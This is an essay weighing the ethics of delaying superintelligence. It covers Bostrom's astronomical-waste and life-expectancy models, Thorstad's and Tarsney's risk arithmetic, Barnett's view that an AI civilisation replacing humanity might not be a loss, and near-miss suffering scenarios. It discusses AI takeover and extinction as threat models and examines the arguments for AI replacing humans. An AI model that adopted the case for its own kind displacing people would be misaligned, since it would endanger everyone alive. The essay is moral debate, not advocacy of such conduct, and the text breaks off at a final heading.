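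The philosopher Nick Beckstead tried to make the argument depend less on the value of creating extra people. Most of us would think conserving a resource about 100 times as important if it would improve the lives of 100 times as many people. The same reasoning applies to an AI error that left humanity alive but made life much worse for every later generation. Beckstead therefore thought the argument should cover any lasting change in humanity's path, not only extinction. A delay that made the future slightly better could then be worthwhile even if it didn't make survival more likely.

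The argument also requires success to lead to a long and safe future. If people still faced a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction every year after a successful launch, civilisation would last about 10,000 years on average, and cutting the launch risk by one percentage point would be worth roughly 110 years of delay. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years requires the annual risk to fall almost to zero and stay there.

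Finally, the formula assumes that an error destroys nearly all value. Barnett (2026) disputes this in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, arguing that AIs that killed us might build a flourishing civilisation of their own. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* questions whether reducing existential risk should be the only priority. But even if a failed launch preserved 90 per cent of the value of a good future, cutting the risk by one percentage point would still be worth a million years of delay, instead of 11 million. The cosmic argument would disappear only if the AIs' civilisation were worth as much as ours, and the deaths of everyone alive would then be the remaining reason for delay.

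### When the argument favours speed

Bostrom argues for putting safety ahead of speed, but that is not the same as recommending delay. A researcher who found a way to make AI one percentage point safer without slowing anyone down would gain the full benefit of the added safety. Bostrom wrote in 2026 that very long delays can "theoretically" be the best choice on impersonal grounds if they lower existential risk.

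The same reasoning counts against a delay that backfires. In a billion-year future, a pause that reduced the chance of success by one hundredth of a percentage point, perhaps by letting a careless rival launch first, would mean an expected loss equivalent to 100,000 years of civilisation. Someone who holds the total view and cites *Astronomical Waste* in support of a pause therefore needs good evidence that the pause would reduce the risk at all, though the size of the reduction hardly matters if the pause is short.

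Other dangers can also cancel the benefit of waiting. Ord puts the risk of extinction from natural causes below one in 1,000 per century. If the risk were one in 1,000 and a successful superintelligence would remove it, a delay of about 1,100 years, far less than 11 million, would cancel a one-percentage-point gain in safety. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens probably make the real limit much shorter.

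*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that delaying superintelligence will tend to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined. This is a reasonable rule of thumb as long as waiting lowers the risk from AI. If other dangers add a tenth of a percentage point of risk each year, a year's delay has to lower the risk from AI by at least about that much for the total view to support it.

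## Objections to letting the cosmic stakes decide

Some people will probably doubt a calculation in which one percentage point of safety is worth 11 million years of waiting. Critics object that it relies on tiny probabilities, or doubt that the future will be long. Others deny that a future run by AI would be wasted, or that extinction is the worst thing that could happen.

### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should bet on God because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs whatever they give up for it. In 2008 Phil Goetz, commenting on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, complained that the case for Friendly AI was becoming the same wager, in which losing the universe is so bad that any chance of it settles the question. Goetz thought Pascal's argument was invalid but had trouble explaining why.

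Nick Tarleton replied that Pascal's wager had two flaws and that Friendly AI shared neither. First, Pascal had no good reason to think Christianity much more likely than an opposite religion in which God saves only unbelievers. Second, anyone who accepts such wagers can be exploited by anyone who promises something enormous. Tarleton didn't explain why AI was different. Presumably he meant that there were specific reasons to think a carelessly built superintelligence would be dangerous, and no equally good reasons to think that care would make it dangerous.

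A later commenter thought this reply left the main problem unsolved. Someone deciding whether to eat an apple would still have to ask whether Jehovah or Zeus wanted them to, since even a slight chance that either god cared would outweigh their hunger. The commenter preferred to cap the value of any outcome. If heaven is worth less than a trillion apples and the odds of either god are far below one in a trillion, the person can ignore both gods and eat. But the cap would have to be very low to rule out delay, since even a future worth a thousand good years justifies an 11-year wait for one percentage point of safety.

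One satire of this reasoning returns to the nanotechnology fears of 1999. It takes an estimate of 10⁵² future lives and supposes that rushing to build friendly AI has a one-in-10⁴⁰ chance of saving them from self-replicating nanobots, for an expected benefit of a trillion lives. A very effective charity today needs about $3,000 to save a life. At that price, the satire concludes, humanity should spend $3 quadrillion on the rush, more than 20 times what the world produces in a year. The satirist then claims a one-in-10⁴⁸ chance of personally building friendly AI and asks for $1 million a year. Over ten years, this comes to $1,000 per expected life saved, less than the charity needs.

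The joke works because nobody can tell a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ from one of 10⁻⁶⁰, or from an equally small probability that the rush makes things worse. Someone could use the same numbers to demand that all AI research stop. Another commenter in 2008 asked whether such reasoning would have delayed the water-wheel, since it had some chance of leading to our downfall.

Estimates of the risk from AI are not that small. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent, and people insure their houses against less likely events. Carl Shulman told Goetz that if the risk from AI were low enough, people could neglect it in favour of dangers such as asteroid impacts, where there are clear ways to spend money to reduce the risk of extinction. So someone who accepts the cosmic stakes still has to compare probabilities.

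The case for delay, though, depends on how much it reduces the risk, and one actor's contribution to that reduction may be minute. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney made a deliberately low estimate of what $1 million could do for humanity's survival. He assumed that if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years, the chance of surviving that long would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of the roughly 10¹⁶ hours this would take, or two trillionths of the total, and so raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney notes that another researcher's figures imply an increase of 10⁻⁷, which is 5 million times as large.

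Tarsney also suggests a way to measure how far a choice depends on remote possibilities. One orders each option's outcomes from worst to best, cuts the same small probability from both ends, and finds how much must be cut before a different option ranks first. For a gift of $1 million to reduce existential risk, he thinks that probability could be as little as 10⁻¹⁸ or more than 10⁻⁸, depending on one's other assumptions.

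A leading laboratory might lower the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 4 per cent by waiting to launch a superintelligence. Its managers would then have to ignore a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe for launching at once to look better. A small company far behind the leaders, by contrast, might change the risk by only one in a billion by waiting, and it may not know in which direction. Tarleton's point about opposite religions then weakens the company's case for waiting, because the chances that delay helps and that it harms may roughly cancel.

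However, it would be a mistake for everyone to ignore small probabilities separately. Suppose 50 companies could each reduce the risk by one in 5,000. If each ignores any effect smaller than one in 1,000, none of them acts, and the risk stays one percentage point higher than it could have been. Companies that can make an agreement should therefore consider its total effect.

### If the danger never ends

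In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that even if we accept expected-value reasoning and the total view, reducing existential risk may have only modest value, especially if the risk is high.

Suppose every century of human life is worth *v* and every century brings the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity has a (1 − *r*) chance of surviving this century, a (1 − *r*)² chance of surviving the next as well, and so on. The expected value of the future is

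*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If existential risk is 20 per cent per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries in expectation, compared with almost a thousand if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose people remove all of this century's risk but none of the risk in later centuries. They are certain to get this century, worth *v*, and then face a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, as before. These add up to *v*/*r*, so the gain is

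*v*/*r* − *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*.

Eliminating the risk for a century is therefore worth *v*, the value of one century, whether the risk was 20 per cent or 2 per cent. A larger risk is a greater danger to escape, but it also shortens the future that survivors can expect. In general, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *fv*.

A reduction of one percentage point is worth 0.01*v*/*r*, which is 50 years of civilisation if the risk is 2 per cent per century but only five years if it is 20 per cent. Someone who expects a 20 per cent risk in every century could accept a delay of about five years for one percentage point of safety, instead of 11 million. That is still much longer than many proposed delays. For that person, Anthropic's six-week postponement would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by about a fortieth of a percentage point.

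Assuming that later centuries will be more valuable than this one strengthens the case for reducing risk less than one might expect. If every century has the same value, cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent is worth a tenth as much as the present century. It is worth half as much as the present century if value grows in proportion to the number of centuries from now, and 4.5 times as much if value grows with the square of that number. If value stays constant, even cutting the risk in every century from 20 to 18 per cent would be worth only five-ninths as much as the present century.

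The stakes become enormous again if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has acquired the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. Suppose this period lasts *N* centuries and is followed by a much safer future worth *V*. Most of the value of removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is then

*f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *V*.

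Here *f* × *r* is the reduction in this century's risk, and (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries of present value, for cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
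| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who faces that daily risk for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die within the year anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

He doubts that the danger will end soon. Greater wisdom might help, but people who expect it rarely explain how it would reduce risk by a factor of hundreds. Several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of humanity, so a world government would have at most 20 times as many people to protect as theirs do. Colonies on Mars would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, but in his model the risk comes from consumption, while most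 pessimists worry about new technology.

Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI itself might end the danger. If a successful superintelligence could prevent later catastrophes, the launch would be a single great risk followed by a long, safe future, and reducing that risk would be very valuable. If success instead left rival powers with more destructive weapons, his low figures would be closer to the truth. A system powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe could also enforce a permanent tyranny. But if people need superintelligence to make them safe, a permanent ban would keep them in danger.

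*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving a billion years. It also notes that two economists' estimates of the annual risk of extinction, 0.1 per cent and 0.01 per cent, imply average futures of 1,000 and 10,000 years. Someone who finds the estimates equally credible should expect 5,500 years. Averaging the two rates first would give only about 1,800 years and hide the fact that most of the expected future comes from the low-risk case.

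Thorstad has said that he prefers to combine several objections, each of which removes part of the case. If someone gives the time of perils a probability of only one in 100,000, the value of reducing risk falls by a factor of 100,000. This would badly weaken the case for a charity whose advantage was already uncertain. It would weaken the case for delay less, because a one-in-100,000 chance of a safe billion years still adds 10,000 years to the expected future, enough to justify waiting about a century to reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point.

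However, that percentage point must be a real gain in the chance of reaching the long future. In another paper, according to a summary, Thorstad argues that leading models inflate the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude. One possible mistake is to confuse the risk in a single period with the cumulative risk over all periods. For humanity to have even a 1 per cent chance of surviving a billion years, or 10 million centuries, the average risk would have to be below about one in 2 million per century.

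### How long an effect lasts

Someone who expects a long future may still doubt that anything done now will predictably improve it. Tarsney examines this doubt by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would save about 333 lives, which he counts as 10,000 years of healthy life. He estimates that work on existential risk would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

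The benefit of surviving lasts until some later event cancels it. A war might destroy civilisation anyway. Or another intelligent species might have evolved to take humanity's place if we had died out, so that our survival no longer made a difference. If such events happen at a rate of *r* per year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−*rt*), and the benefit lasts 1/*r* years on average.

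Suppose humanity stays on Earth and enjoys 6 billion years of healthy life each year. The expected benefit of the work on existential risk is then about

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ / *r* = 0.00012/*r*.

This exceeds the 10,000 years from public health only if *r* is below about 0.000000012, or one cancelling event every 83 million years. If people settle space at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of time. The threshold then rises to about 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years, which is much easier to meet.

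These thresholds depend heavily on Tarsney's cautious assumptions. If $1 million improved the odds by one in 10 billion, and the solar system eventually held 100 times as much welfare as now, the threshold without space travel would rise to about 0.6 per cent a year. Uncertainty also favours work on existential risk. Even if there is only a one-in-1,000 chance that humanity settles space, and a one-in-1,000 chance that cancelling events then become as rare as one in a million years, the work is about 47 times as valuable as public health in expectation. But this result depends on a very small probability of a vast benefit, so anyone persuaded by Goetz's objection has reason to distrust it.

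For a delay by a leading developer to do more good than harm, humanity would have to survive for far less time afterward. Suppose waiting a year reduces the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, but 60 million people die who would each have had 30 more healthy years. The delay loses 1.8 billion healthy years. Its expected benefit is 0.001 × 6 billion, or 6 million healthy years, for every year that humanity goes on to survive. The benefit equals the loss if humanity survives for 300 years, even if no one leaves Earth.

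The long-range prediction is also fairly simple. Extinction is permanent, whereas people can reverse a reform or might have adopted it later anyway. For this reason, Tarsney suspects that work on existential risk has longer-lasting effects than work on institutions or values. For delay, the harder prediction is about the next few years, because a developer has to know whether waiting will make the launch safer.

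### Whether AI could replace us

Tarsney's point about replacement is especially important if the danger is AI, because the replacement could arrive at the same moment as the catastrophe. Matthew Barnett's argument against using the cosmic stakes to justify delay begins here. It has four premises:

1. The cosmic case for delay rests on the total view, which values the future for the welfare it contains.
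2. The total view gives an AI's welfare the same weight as a human's.
3. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, but an AI that did so could build one and expand through space.
4. We have no good reason to expect the AI's civilisation to contain much less welfare than ours would have.

Barnett concludes that people who would accept a long delay to avoid a small risk of replacement are usually relying, knowingly or not, on a preference for the human species. He compares replacement by AI to the ordinary succession of generations, in which everyone alive eventually dies and others carry on. He agrees that the deaths of everyone now living would be a disaster, but he counts it as about 8 billion deaths, which can be weighed against the deaths that delay would cause.

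The third premise is plausible for a superintelligence, but less so for a weaker system. An AI might be able to design a lethal pathogen but not to run power stations and chip factories once the people who maintained them were dead. In that case, the developer's error would end civilisation as surely as an asteroid strike would.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. AIs might not be conscious, in which case a galaxy full of them might contain no welfare. Barnett replies that many of the people who make the cosmic argument also hold that consciousness depends on what a mind computes, not what it is made of, so they should expect some AIs to be conscious. He adds that commercial pressure will produce AIs with complex preferences, and that if AIs had no preferences, there would be less reason to fear a takeover. But a system that acts effectively towards a goal could take over even if achieving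 that goal were not good for the system. Barnett's answer relies on a theory of welfare that many people reject.

Conscious AIs might also value little that matters. Some of Barnett's critics said that future humans would share much of our outlook through common genes and culture, while an AI would not. He answered that the AIs people actually build will learn from human writing and training. This is a reasonable point about AIs in general, but the AI at issue here has killed or overpowered everybody. That would suggest that it cares little about other beings' welfare, although an AI devoted to total welfare might conceivably do the same to make room for happier minds.

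Others object that AI would wrong the people it displaced, however well it used the universe afterwards. Barnett's own account of the disaster allows for this. It is a strong reason to avoid a takeover, but it depends on the number of people wronged, so it doesn't restore the case for letting the cosmic stakes decide. Barnett also imagines a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive gets a century of utopia, then a painless end, and sentient aliens inherit the world. In the other, everyone alive gets two hellish years and is followed by new humans. He expects most people to choose utopia. They probably would, but this shows only that continuing the species matters less than avoiding terrible lives, not that it is worth nothing.

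Barnett says we know too little to assume that an AI civilisation would be better or worse than ours. Let *k* be the expected value of an AI civilisation divided by that of a human one. Delaying AI by ten years to gain one percentage point of safety would do more harm than good only if *k* were at least about 0.999999. If *k* is above 1, the cosmic stakes are just as large but become a reason to let the AI take over. The stakes disappear only if the two civilisations have almost exactly the same expected value, and Tarsney calls a similar balance between good and bad futures an improbable coincidence.

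Barnett can reply that nobody knows enough to choose any value of *k*, so the decision should rest on other considerations. This is his best reply, but it doesn't clearly favour speed. A takeover may be impossible to reverse, so people who don't know whether AIs can be conscious have some reason to find out before risking one. His conclusion therefore depends on either treating an AI civilisation as roughly equal in expected value to ours, or setting the comparison aside and judging the decision by its effects on people alive now. Someone who holds the total view and thinks our civilisation would probably be even slightly better than an AI one still has a cosmic reason to prevent a takeover.

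### Outcomes worse than extinction

Most of these calculations treat extinction as the worst result and give it a value of zero, but a future full of suffering would be worse. Shulman's comparison with asteroids explicitly left out AI "hell-worlds", and another commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* recommended Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer keeps the last humans alive to torture them.

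People who give priority to preventing severe suffering worry more about an AI whose design is nearly right than about one that hates us. An AI whose only goal is to solve a mathematical problem would have no use for people and would probably kill them. An AI built to care for people would keep them alive and might create many more. If it had learned to value human survival but not freedom from pain, or had mistaken the appearance of happiness for happiness, it could maintain miserable lives on an enormous scale. A reversed sign in the AI's objective, like the one in OpenAI's 2019 accident, could be even worse.

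This complicates the case for delay because safety work might turn a hopeless design into a nearly correct one. The figures below are invented. In the last column, success counts as 100, extinction as 0, and a near miss as −500.

| Launch | Success | Extinction | Near miss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 49% | 1% | 45 |
| After a short delay | 60% | 36% | 4% | 40 |
| After a long delay | 80% | 19% | 1% | 75 |

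The short delay makes success more likely and extinction less likely, but it lowers the expected value because it also makes a near miss more likely. If a near miss were only three times as bad as success is good, the short delay would be slightly better than launching now. For someone who thinks extreme suffering outweighs any amount of happiness, even a tiny increase in the chance of a near miss would make the short delay worse than launching now. In this example, the long delay is best by nearly everyone's values, since it also eliminates most of the near misses that the short delay adds.

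The probability of near misses is very uncertain. Most mistaken goals would give an AI no reason to keep suffering people alive. But current models have learned so much about human values that a fault in a model may be more likely to produce a distorted version of those values than unrelated goals. Many distortions would be mild. An AI that gave people too little privacy or too much entertainment might still provide a good future.

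The concern affects what developers should do during a delay as well as how long it should last. They could look for errors that reverse or distort a goal, make sure a person can stop the system when its behaviour changes, and design it so that a failure leaves it inactive. Someone worried mainly about suffering may prefer three months of this work to a year spent making the system understand human wishes in finer detail.

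The same concern can also lead to a much longer delay. If an advanced civilisation contained 10³⁸ minds at a time and only one in a billion suffered terribly, that would still be 10²⁹ minds. Someone who counts happiness and suffering equally could regard this as a small flaw in a wonderful future, but someone who gives suffering overriding priority might not want civilisation to expand into space at all, and would see little loss in leaving the stars unused. But they would still have to count the suffering from disease and poverty that a working superintelligence could have ended sooner.

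## What delay costs people alive today

People alive today could lose their lives whether advanced AI is delayed or rushed, so setting aside the cosmic stakes doesn't settle the matter in favour of speed. Worldwide, 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, most of them from disease and ageing. If an aligned superintelligence could cure nearly everything that kills them, each year of delay would result in roughly as many deaths as the Second World War.

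On the person-affecting view, developers have to weigh deaths during a delay against the roughly 8 billion that a catastrophe would cause. Barnett, who gives priority to people now alive, would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. Both choices result in fewer expected deaths. The one-year delay would prevent 800 million expected deaths from catastrophe, while 62 million people would die during the year. The ten-year delay would prevent 80 million, while 620 million people would die over the decade. Barnett's own figure for the decade, nearly a billion, is too high at the present rate. Delay breaks even when each year lowers the risk by about 0.8 of a percentage point.

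That break-even figure assumes that superintelligence would prevent every death and that an immediate launch would almost certainly succeed. If either assumption is false, delay would cause fewer deaths.

### What Bostrom granted in 2003

In the last part of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considered the case where nobody now alive lives long enough to share in the settlement of space. Extinction would then cut perhaps 40 years from each of about 6 billion lives. He thought this loss was comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

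But a cure for ageing might arrive in time for some people alive today to live enormously long lives. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1 per cent, given how often technological forecasts fail. The prospect of such long lives means people would lose far more by dying in a catastrophe, or by dying of old age a year before the cure arrived. He concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian should put more emphasis on speed than a total utilitarian does, but he didn't say whether speed would outweigh safety. He was also unsure how much vast resources would improve anyone's life, and observed that Bill Gates did not seem dramatically better off than people with far less money.

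### Launching now or never

In 2026 Bostrom tried to quantify the tradeoff between building superintelligence sooner and making it safer. In reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he points out that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, only later. He compares the choice to that of a heart patient who can expect to live several more months without surgery. Waiting for a better surgeon corresponds to doing more safety research. The decision also depends on how much risk the patient will tolerate and how much better life would be after surgery.

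The comparison fits people near death better than people with decades to live. A patient with months left can't wait long for a better surgeon, but the average person in Bostrom's own model has 40 years left, and a patient with that much time would probably postpone a dangerous operation until surgeons had improved a good deal.

His first model leaves out waiting altogether, so developers either launch superintelligence at once or never launch it. The 40 years come from a global life expectancy at birth of roughly 73 and a median age of a little over 30. For life after a successful launch, Bostrom assumes that medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live on average for 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, more years. If *x* is the chance that the launch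 immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. At a 95 per cent risk, for example, a launch gives the average person 70 expected years instead of 40.

The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the hazard rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400 in the example), and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the value of a year of life before and after. The table gives the highest risk at which launching is better than never launching.

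| Remaining years if the launch succeeds | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

If success adds only 20 years, people are risking 40 years to gain 20, so success has to be at least twice as likely as failure, and the threshold falls to 33 per cent. If life also becomes twice as good, the 60 years are worth 120 of today's, and the threshold rises to 67 per cent. These lower figures assume that superintelligence fails to stop ageing, but an extra 20 years for everyone alive would still be a huge medical achievement.

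The thresholds also depend on the assumption that a life 35 times as long is 35 times as good. Bostrom doubts that most people see it this way, since few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. One way to model someone who would refuse the toss is to assume that the value of a life grows only with the square root of its length. The thresholds would then fall from 97 and 33 per cent to 83 and 18 per cent.

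In the version of the paper on his website, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that we can expect to live longer if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the version he posted on the forum LessWrong, he calls this only "plausible". "Plausible" is the right word, because the result depends heavily on what the superintelligence could do for medicine.

### Whether the cures would come quickly

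The world has perhaps tens of thousands of leading biomedical scientists. In the optimistic case, AI could do all of their work, and hundreds of millions of copies might work on medicine at once, each better than the best human. A cure for cancer that people would otherwise find in 2200 might then arrive within a few years.

But testing, approval and distribution often hold up a treatment, rather than a shortage of researchers. Scientists designed one of the first COVID-19 vaccines within days in January 2020, but the main trials and regulatory approval took until December, and the vaccine took much longer to reach most of the world. Supporters of speed can answer that a few years of trials would matter little. If AGI arrived in 2035 and the cancer cure reached patients in 2040, they would still have it 160 years early. AI might also find reliable ways to test drugs without human trials,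 and could plan drug manufacturing and train the workers. Treatments for ageing may be harder to speed up, since the direct way to show that they keep people alive for longer is to wait and see.

Bostrom himself thinks these bottlenecks would probably keep AI just short of AGI from reducing death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long trials and then reach enough people. Yet in his model, death rates fall to that of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as a launch succeeds. A superintelligence would be better at getting around these obstacles, but some would probably remain.

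Correcting for this hardly changes the threshold. If the death rate stayed at its present level for 20 years after a successful launch before falling, the average person could expect about 865 more years instead of 1,400, and the threshold would be 95 per cent instead of 97. Slow trials don't make delay much less harmful either. If the trials can't begin until the superintelligence has designed the drugs, launching a year later delays every cure by a year. Delay does less harm only if people use the wait to speed up the later steps, for instance by building factories or reforming drug approval.

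Whether the long lives come at all matters far more. If an aligned superintelligence had a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise changed nothing, the threshold would be 77 per cent. With a one-in-100 chance, it would be about 25 per cent. Nobody has stopped ageing in a human being, so it is hard to be confident which of these figures is closest.

The cures also have to reach ordinary people. About 5 million children a year die before age five, many from diseases that doctors already know how to treat. One commenter on Bostrom's paper imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would get the life-extending treatment, in which case average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. This is surely too pessimistic, since many drugs become cheap once their patents expire. But finding every cure would not by itself save children whose parents can't afford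 existing medicines.

### Medicine without superintelligence

The figure of 40 remaining years assumes that medicine makes no great progress on its own. Bostrom later relaxes this assumption and suggests that it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years. The first five years would carry the usual risk of death and the other 45 about a tenth of it, so the total risk would be less than that of ten years at present rates.

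Bostrom models the progress of AI safety in great detail but doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. A commenter complained about the omission, and Bostrom gave no number in his replies either. He wrote that progress on longevity had been slow so far, that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and that this was another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

Some people want to slow general-purpose AI but continue specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, to get the medical benefits without the danger. Barnett expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general AI agents that can replace workers in many jobs. He argues that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have led to widespread MRI machines, because those also required other industries, including one that could liquefy helium on a large scale. He thinks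 general agents are the most useful for the same reason they are the most dangerous, so developers can't remove the danger without losing much of the benefit.

His example is also some evidence against rapid cures from a superintelligence, which would need new industries too, though it could help to build them. He is probably right that specialised AI alone won't reverse ageing soon, but it could reduce deaths during a delay without doing so. If ordinary research and specialised AI prevented a third of present deaths, a third fewer people would die during each year of waiting. Specialised systems would bring their own dangers, since one that could design vaccines against viruses might also help someone to design a plague.

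### The same patients

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Soares and Yudkowsky accept that people would die if a safe superintelligence were delayed, and they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never built one. But they think a system built in a hurry "kills exactly the same people" it was supposed to cure, along with everyone else. They deny that the only options are to build it now or never, and say the sick and dying have a better chance if humanity stops and puts its effort into biomedical research, narrow AI and brain preservation.

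Their first point greatly reduces the expected number of lives lost to delay when the risk is high. Someone who dies while developers wait would have lived only if an immediate launch had succeeded. At a 95 per cent risk, a year's delay therefore loses about 3 million lives in expectation, not 62 million, and is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by as little as 0.04 of a percentage point. Bostrom's model still favours launching over never launching at that level of risk, which is compatible with this result because a very dangerous launch can be better than certain death from old age and still much worse than waiting. For someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent, though, the reply makes little difference, since nearly all of those 62 million people could have lived.

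The most unusual alternative is to preserve people's brains at death so that later medicine can revive them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI capable of offering immortality could almost surely restore a person from a well-preserved brain. If so, people who died during a delay might still receive the benefits, and the strongest reason for hurrying would largely disappear. The argument is difficult for anyone who expects superintelligence to make extraordinary medical advances but doubts that it could revive people from preserved brains.

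Bostrom agreed in the comments on his paper that progress in preservation would be a reason to wait longer. He thought there was a decent chance that existing methods had been good enough for decades, yet almost nobody uses them, partly because people don't want to be cut off from the life they know. So preservation could greatly reduce the harm of delay, but at present it does so for only a tiny fraction of the people who die. Someone who fears dying before a cure arrives can still sign up for preservation, which puts nobody else at risk.

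### Leaving out future generations

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström objected that Bostrom had left out future generations, who were central to much of his earlier work. Häggström also thought the model did not account for what living people want. He doubted that an average person would accept a 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000.

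Others made similar objections under the LessWrong version. The researcher Jan Kulveit wrote that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years leaves this out. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, compared the paper's standpoint to that of a person who doesn't mind killing others to avoid death. He added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

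Bostrom replied that he did not think the person-affecting view was correct, all things considered. He thought it might deserve some seats in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories share influence over a decision, and that it was useful to work out each theory's implications separately. He answered Kulveit's point about children by saying that love for one's parents is a reason to hurry, just as love for one's children is a reason to wait.

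The trouble with this defence is that the 97 per cent threshold falls sharply once future generations are given any substantial weight. For someone who expects humanity to survive without superintelligence, and who values its continuation after the present generation as much as 1,400 years of life for everybody now alive, the threshold is 49 per cent. If they value it ten times as much, which is still far below the figures in *Astronomical Waste*, the threshold is 9 per cent.

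Barnett defends giving present people priority, arguing that we can predict effects over the next few decades much better than over billions of years, and that most people apply this standard to housing, medicine and war. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, he added that if every possible future person counts, the billions now alive count for almost nothing by comparison, which he called "a ghastly moral stance". He also doubted that the public cares much about the distant future. He pointed to falling birth rates, a politics that mostly concerns the living, and a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way.

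Habryka answered that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily. Bostrom replied that governments still spend far more on present voters, and often leave debts to their successors. This evidence fits the view that people care about future generations, but less than about themselves and their families. It is enough to reject the cosmic argument as an account of what most people value, but it doesn't justify giving future generations no weight.

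Barnett also says that a government that blocks a cure harms the patients who die without it, much as a gunman who stopped a surgeon from operating would harm the patient. A commenter objected that the disease harms the patients and the government merely fails to help them. Even if Barnett is right, his charge applies mainly to bans, because he distinguishes preventing progress by force from choosing not to pursue it, and a company that postpones its own launch uses no force. He acknowledges that his case for acceleration depends in large part on the risk being low, so he is not defending a launch when the risk is anywhere near 97 per cent.

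### How people read the 97 per cent

The model gives the same value to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97 per cent of humanity. One critic used this to describe a bargain in which a superintelligence kills 97 people in every 100 and gives the other three 1,400 years each. The average is slightly higher than the 40 years everyone would otherwise have, so the bargain scores better in the model, though nearly everyone would find it monstrous. For anyone who cares even a little about later generations, a 97 per cent chance of extinction is worse still, because in the bargain some people are sure to survive and have children.

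Bostrom answered that it would be "highly misleading" to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable based on this model. He meant only to show that life expectancy rises at any lower risk, because he had seen opponents of AI suggest the opposite. He called the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrary. The simple model leaves out how unequally the years are shared. He also thought there might be moral reasons to distinguish a lottery that kills people from allowing a risky technology to proceed. The paper states that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

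Häggström thought such disclaimers gave Bostrom deniability. He expected Bostrom to fall back on them when criticised, while readers concluded that speed is good, and he dreaded policymakers reading the paper literally. The response of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests that the worry was reasonable. In issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2026) summarised the paper and wrote in the headline that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it". He added that slowing down might make sense at the very end, but would be risky.

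The 97 per cent figure is a reason to reject a permanent ban, at least for someone who cares only about people now alive and expects ageing to be curable. A developer can't use it to choose between launching this year and launching next year, because that choice depends on how much safer the extra year would make the launch. Bostrom made it easier for careless readers to use the figure that way by starting with a choice between now and never, which even Yudkowsky and Soares reject.

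## How long it would be worth waiting

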